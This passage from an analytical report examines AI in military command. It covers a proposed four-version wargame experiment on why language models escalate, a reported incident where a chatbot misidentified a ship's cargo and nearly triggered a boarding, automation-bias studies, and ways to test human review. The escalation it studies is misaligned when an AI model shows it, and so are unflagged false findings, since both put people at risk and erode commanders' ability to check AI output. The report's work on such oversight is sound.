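League and Dawson propose to take one fixed version of one model and one scenario, and to vary two things separately: whether the game sets the goal, and whether the player picks from a menu. That gives four versions of the game. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of escalation, if it is the whole story:

| Version of the game | If the goal is the cause | If the menu is the cause | If the model or its training text is the cause |
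|---|---|---|---|
| Own goal, free moves | Low | Low | High |
| Own goal, menu | Low | High | High |
| Set goal, free moves | High | Low | High |
| Set goal, menu | High | High | High |

League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough, and that seems about right. Researchers need about 80 games of each of the four versions, or 320 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of telling an escalation rate of 20 percent from one of 40 percent. The coastal crisis would make a good scenario if the missile, the jammer and the intrusion were all available, because researchers could also see from the same runs how the model uses cyber operations.

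If escalation were high in all four versions, the model and its training text would remain possible causes. Researchers could then take a model with public weights and train one copy further on writing about restraint and ending wars, and another on the same amount of unrelated text. If only the first copy escalated less, the training text would be a large part of the cause. Researchers could also compare a model before and after RLHF to see how much that later training adds to escalation.

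None of this would show whether the model escalates more than people do unless people also played, at least in the version with a set goal and the version where players have their own. With 80 teams per version, each as large as those in the Taiwan Strait game, that would take about 700 experts. A cheaper start would be to use online volunteers, who showed restraint similar to that of the experts in an earlier crisis game.

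## How people decide when AI is in the chain of command

A language model that escalates too readily or gets a fact wrong does little harm if the people who read its answers notice. In the spring of 2026, American forces were already preparing to board a Chinese cargo ship when officials noticed that the intelligence report behind the operation was based on a chatbot's error.

### The Chinese ship

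CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* follows their account. The ship was in the Middle East at the height of the war with Iran. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The intelligence had come from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, according to the Hindustan Times. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public information and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the findings into the standard format, and sent the report up the chain of command.

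Commanders treated the report as accurate. Boarding teams were getting ready and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely. They found that its content came from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

This second reading was the check that worked, and it was close to the last one possible. What prompted it isn't publicly known. The system worked, though late, if officials routinely re-examine the intelligence before any boarding, but the United States was lucky if one officer happened to be suspicious.

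The earlier checks failed because nobody who handled the report before the aircraft took off compared the chatbot's conclusion with the intelligence it was supposed to summarise. The analyst should have done so. The report's formatting probably made this worse. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, warn that people defer more to a language model when they imagine that it reasons and seeks the truth as a person does. But this report looked like any other, so the commanders, who were trusting the analyst, may not have known that they had a model to be wary of.

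*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) warns that AI may determine which options a commander gets to weigh. Something similar happened with the ship. The commanders could still choose whether and how to board it, but a chatbot and one analyst had already settled the question of what it was carrying.

The accounts don't identify who had the authority to order the boarding. Suppose Washington had told a naval commander in advance that he could board any ship carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The report would have met that condition, so he could have ordered the boarding without asking anyone else. Fewer people would have read the report, and they would probably have had less access to the intelligence behind it. He would still have needed hours to get aircraft and boarding teams into place, and someone might have found the mistake in that time. In the radar case, the cyber team can open the breaker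 seconds after the order, so there is no similar delay in which to find a mistake.

Much of the story remains unconfirmed. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or which AI tool the analyst had used, according to Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* adds that the tool may or may not have been GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform. The Hindustan Times found no official statement from the Pentagon or the command in Hawaii, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). All these outlets rely on CNN, so they do not independently confirm its account. The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion, and China might have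 responded to a boarding with only a furious protest.

### Do soldiers trust AI too much?

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias. To measure how common it is, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little tended to trust it too much, and those with the most judged it better. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 702 young, university-educated people from that survey with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the same test in 2025.

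Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the participant then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

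In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of rounds with AI advice and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Those rounds include ones where the advice was right, so the figures understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it. Using a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background and performance in the practice rounds, the researchers estimate that chance at 18 percent for the public and 8 percent for the cadets. The model can't adjust for the three years between the surveys, during which chatbots became common.

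Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. If it were accurate, distrust would be a much bigger problem than excessive trust. The study counted participants as rejecting correct advice if they didn't switch answers after receiving it. The comparison covers 1,592 trials for the public and 516 for the cadets, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice that the design should have produced (about 1,560 and 524). So the count seems to include rounds in which the advice confirmed a correct first answer and participants had no reason to switch.

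Distrust of automated systems can still cause deaths. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the result under extreme stress.

A second experiment, with serving military personnel, also found more distrust than trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes tests with a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, the 2,015 Israeli participants were strongly averse to the algorithm's advice, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendations reduced this aversion and led participants to evaluate them more thoughtfully.

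Reducing people's aversion to AI advice helps only when the advice is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations increased misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. The chatbot could almost certainly have written a persuasive explanation of why the ship's cargo was suspicious.

Soldiers may also ignore such tools. The Australian Army Research Centre published experiments that give reason to doubt that decision-support systems affect soldiers' choices much in either direction.

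These results are encouraging about young officers, but they don't apply very well to the ship case. A cadet could see from the aircraft that the advice was wrong, whereas the analyst would have had to recheck the underlying intelligence. The researchers also told the cadets how well tested the source of the advice was, so the cadets knew it might be unreliable. And the West Point experiment could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In the radar case, a summary that leaves out the early-warning site could cause such an error.

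Better software may not solve this. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an old system is wrong in 10 percent of reports and its wary users catch 80 percent of the errors, so two bad reports in every hundred get through. If a new system is wrong in only 4 percent of reports, but its users have relaxed and catch 40 percent of the errors, more bad reports get through, at 2.4 in every hundred.

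### When the rival uses AI

Commanders also have to judge an opponent whose staff may be using AI. In the 2023 game run by CSIS, players put about the same overall pressure on the rival in the opening crisis whether or not they had an estimate of its AI capabilities. But those without the estimate chose more medium-strength responses (23, against 14 in the other group), partly to probe what the rival could do. Those with it made more of the mildest moves because they expected the rival's AI to detect weak signals.

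In the second round of the game, the rival fired cruise missiles at an ally's bases and killed four of the players' military advisers. In the third, it attacked their satellites, airfields and early-warning radars. Players who knew about the rival's AI responded with limited strikes. Those who did not know about it chose a stronger conventional attack, reasoning that escalating now might prevent worse later. Both groups gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk.

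The difference in the third round was statistically significant, but it's weak evidence. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26 percent chance that at least one would look significant at the usual level. The players also discussed the crisis in groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed a whole group. In that case, the 29 players provide less evidence than 29 independent observations would.

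The players' comments may be more useful than the statistics. Some worried that attacking the rival's communications would leave its algorithms giving worse advice, based on outdated information. The task force's power cut could have this effect. The opponent's software would lose the radar and the early-warning site at the same moment, and the opponent's leaders would be relying on that software to interpret the loss.

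A future game could also give half the players an AI adviser that occasionally makes a serious mistake, to test how officials handle their own side's AI.

### The disputed strike in Iran

The most serious allegation about AI in the war with Iran is that it contributed to the deaths of more than 160 civilians. OECD's *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* attributes the deaths to an "AI-enabled target recognition error". But the text is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents. It gives no date or place for the strike, does not identify the system and cites no inquiry. The article behind the entry was about a contract for software to detect mines in the Strait of Hormuz. The entry's explanation classifies the event as a possible future hazard because the article reported no actual harm.

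A UN mission has found grounds to believe that the United States committed war crimes in Iran, according to The Straits Times. Such a finding concerns whether attacks were lawful. It would not by itself show what part software played in choosing a target, or establish that AI caused any deaths. AI could have played a central part in a strike, or none, whether or not the strike was lawful.

AI was almost certainly involved in the campaign as a whole. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. At that volume, terrible mistakes are likely under any method. If only one target in a thousand were wrong, there would be at least 13 wrong strikes. A single wrong strike therefore can't show whether using AI led to more or fewer mistakes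 than human staffs would have made.

The speed doesn't prove that people stopped checking targets either. The war began on 28 February and the article appeared on 13 April, so the average was at least 290 targets a day. About 37 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting throughout. But the average doesn't show the load on the busiest days. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that after about two weeks a force is working through its prepared list and commanders demand new targets. Those new targets are likely to get the least scrutiny.

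An essay from the Carnegie Endowment separates AI's effect on how people respond to a recommendation from its effect on how many lawful targets a force can find and attack. An inquiry into the deaths would have to consider both. It would need the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the age of the data behind it, and a record of what the reviewer opened and for how long. It should also find out who set the confidence level at which the system could propose a target. Kahn and colleagues note that early reports about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, described operators who had only seconds to decide. They think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, retraining the operators would not have helped much.

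### Three remedies

Armed forces could require analysts to mark any content that AI has produced. This would take almost no effort, and in the case of the ship, the first reader would have known that AI was involved, which officials discovered only when aircraft were in the air. But once most reports involve some AI, readers will get used to the mark. The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from an AI system (6.5 percent) as after advice from a human analyst (6.1 percent). They responded much more to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers more often when it had been extensively tested (8.5 percent) than when it was still in testing (4.6 percent). A useful mark would therefore include the tool's error rate on this kind of question and the original document that supports each claim.

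A second source could have caught the error directly, provided it was independent. An invented example shows how much depends on that. Say that one in every 1,000 ships that analysts ask about really carries parts for nuclear weapons. The chatbot flags 90 percent of those ships, but also 1 percent of the innocent ones. The chance that a flagged ship is guilty is then:

(0.001 × 0.9) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.08

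| What the commander has | Chance that the ship carries the parts |
|---|---|
| The chatbot's report | 8% |
| A second report that uses the same chatbot and data | 8% |
| A second report, equally good, that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 14% |
| A second report, equally good and fully independent | 89% |

A commander with two partly dependent reports might feel nearly certain that a ship is guilty when he should still think it is probably innocent. AI models tend to share errors, so the second source should be something like a photograph of the loading or an agent in the port.

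The last remedy is to require more time before any act against a major power. Waiting would have done little harm in the case of the ship, because a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean and a navy can follow it. The benefit of waiting depends on how quickly a check finds mistakes. If finding one takes six hours on average, with a constant chance of success at any moment, the check will find 86 percent of errors in twelve hours but only 15 percent in one hour. The staff can keep preparing during the wait, as they did here, although aircraft circling a Chinese ship may alarm Beijing before anyone has boarded it.

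A waiting rule works best when the major power is a bystander, as China was in the war with Iran. In a war between two major powers, almost every act would fall under the rule, and commanders would soon get exemptions. The task force on the coast, for example, could not wait twelve hours once the radar crew had changed power lines.

In the ship case, an independent source would have been the best of the three measures, and a waiting period would have given someone time to find one. Marking shows staff which reports most need a second source. None of this is standard practice yet. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no common guidelines for catching them. A former senior official told CNN that the government's own tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Atalan and Reynolds, in *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy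 Decisions*, recommend tailoring models to national security work, which could reduce the number of errors, but people would still have to find the rest.

There may also be fewer of those people in future. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen finds that smaller, AI-supported staffs produce better options faster than large traditional ones, but need experts to verify the AI's recommendations. If headquarters cut posts, fewer people will be left who might question a report like the one about the ship.

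### How to tell whether human review works

The share of AI recommendations that people approve is a poor measure of how well they review them. A reviewer who approves 98 percent may be careless, or the system may be right 98 percent of the time. A force needs to know how often the system's recommendations are wrong, what share of those errors reviewers catch, and how many correct recommendations they reject. It also needs the same figures for reports that people write without AI to tell whether the new method is worse than the old one.

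*AI for Military Decision Making* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that units appoint officers to document system flaws and user mistakes, as the services already do with accidents. The ship would belong in such a record. But the record would contain only the errors that somebody noticed, so a headquarters that noticed none of its errors would have an empty one.

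Planting known errors would avoid this problem. Airports test baggage screeners this way, sometimes showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. A command could insert false cargo reports into an exercise, or into daily work with a safeguard that stops them before anyone acts on them. It would need about 200 planted errors per review method to reliably distinguish a method that catches 80 percent of errors from one that catches 90 percent. If 2 percent of real reports were wrong, finding 200 natural errors would require checking about 10,000 reports per method.

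Two separate reviews of the same reports also make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 errors appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all errors, which puts the total at around 60. Together the teams found 50, so both missed about ten. This works only if the teams don't overlook the same things. If both rely on the same model, the estimate will be too low.

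The command should also record how long the staff took to catch each error and how long they had before the operation. A review that finds 95 percent of errors within a day would have been good enough for the ship, but it would be too slow at 02:05, when the task force has five minutes to decide about the breaker.
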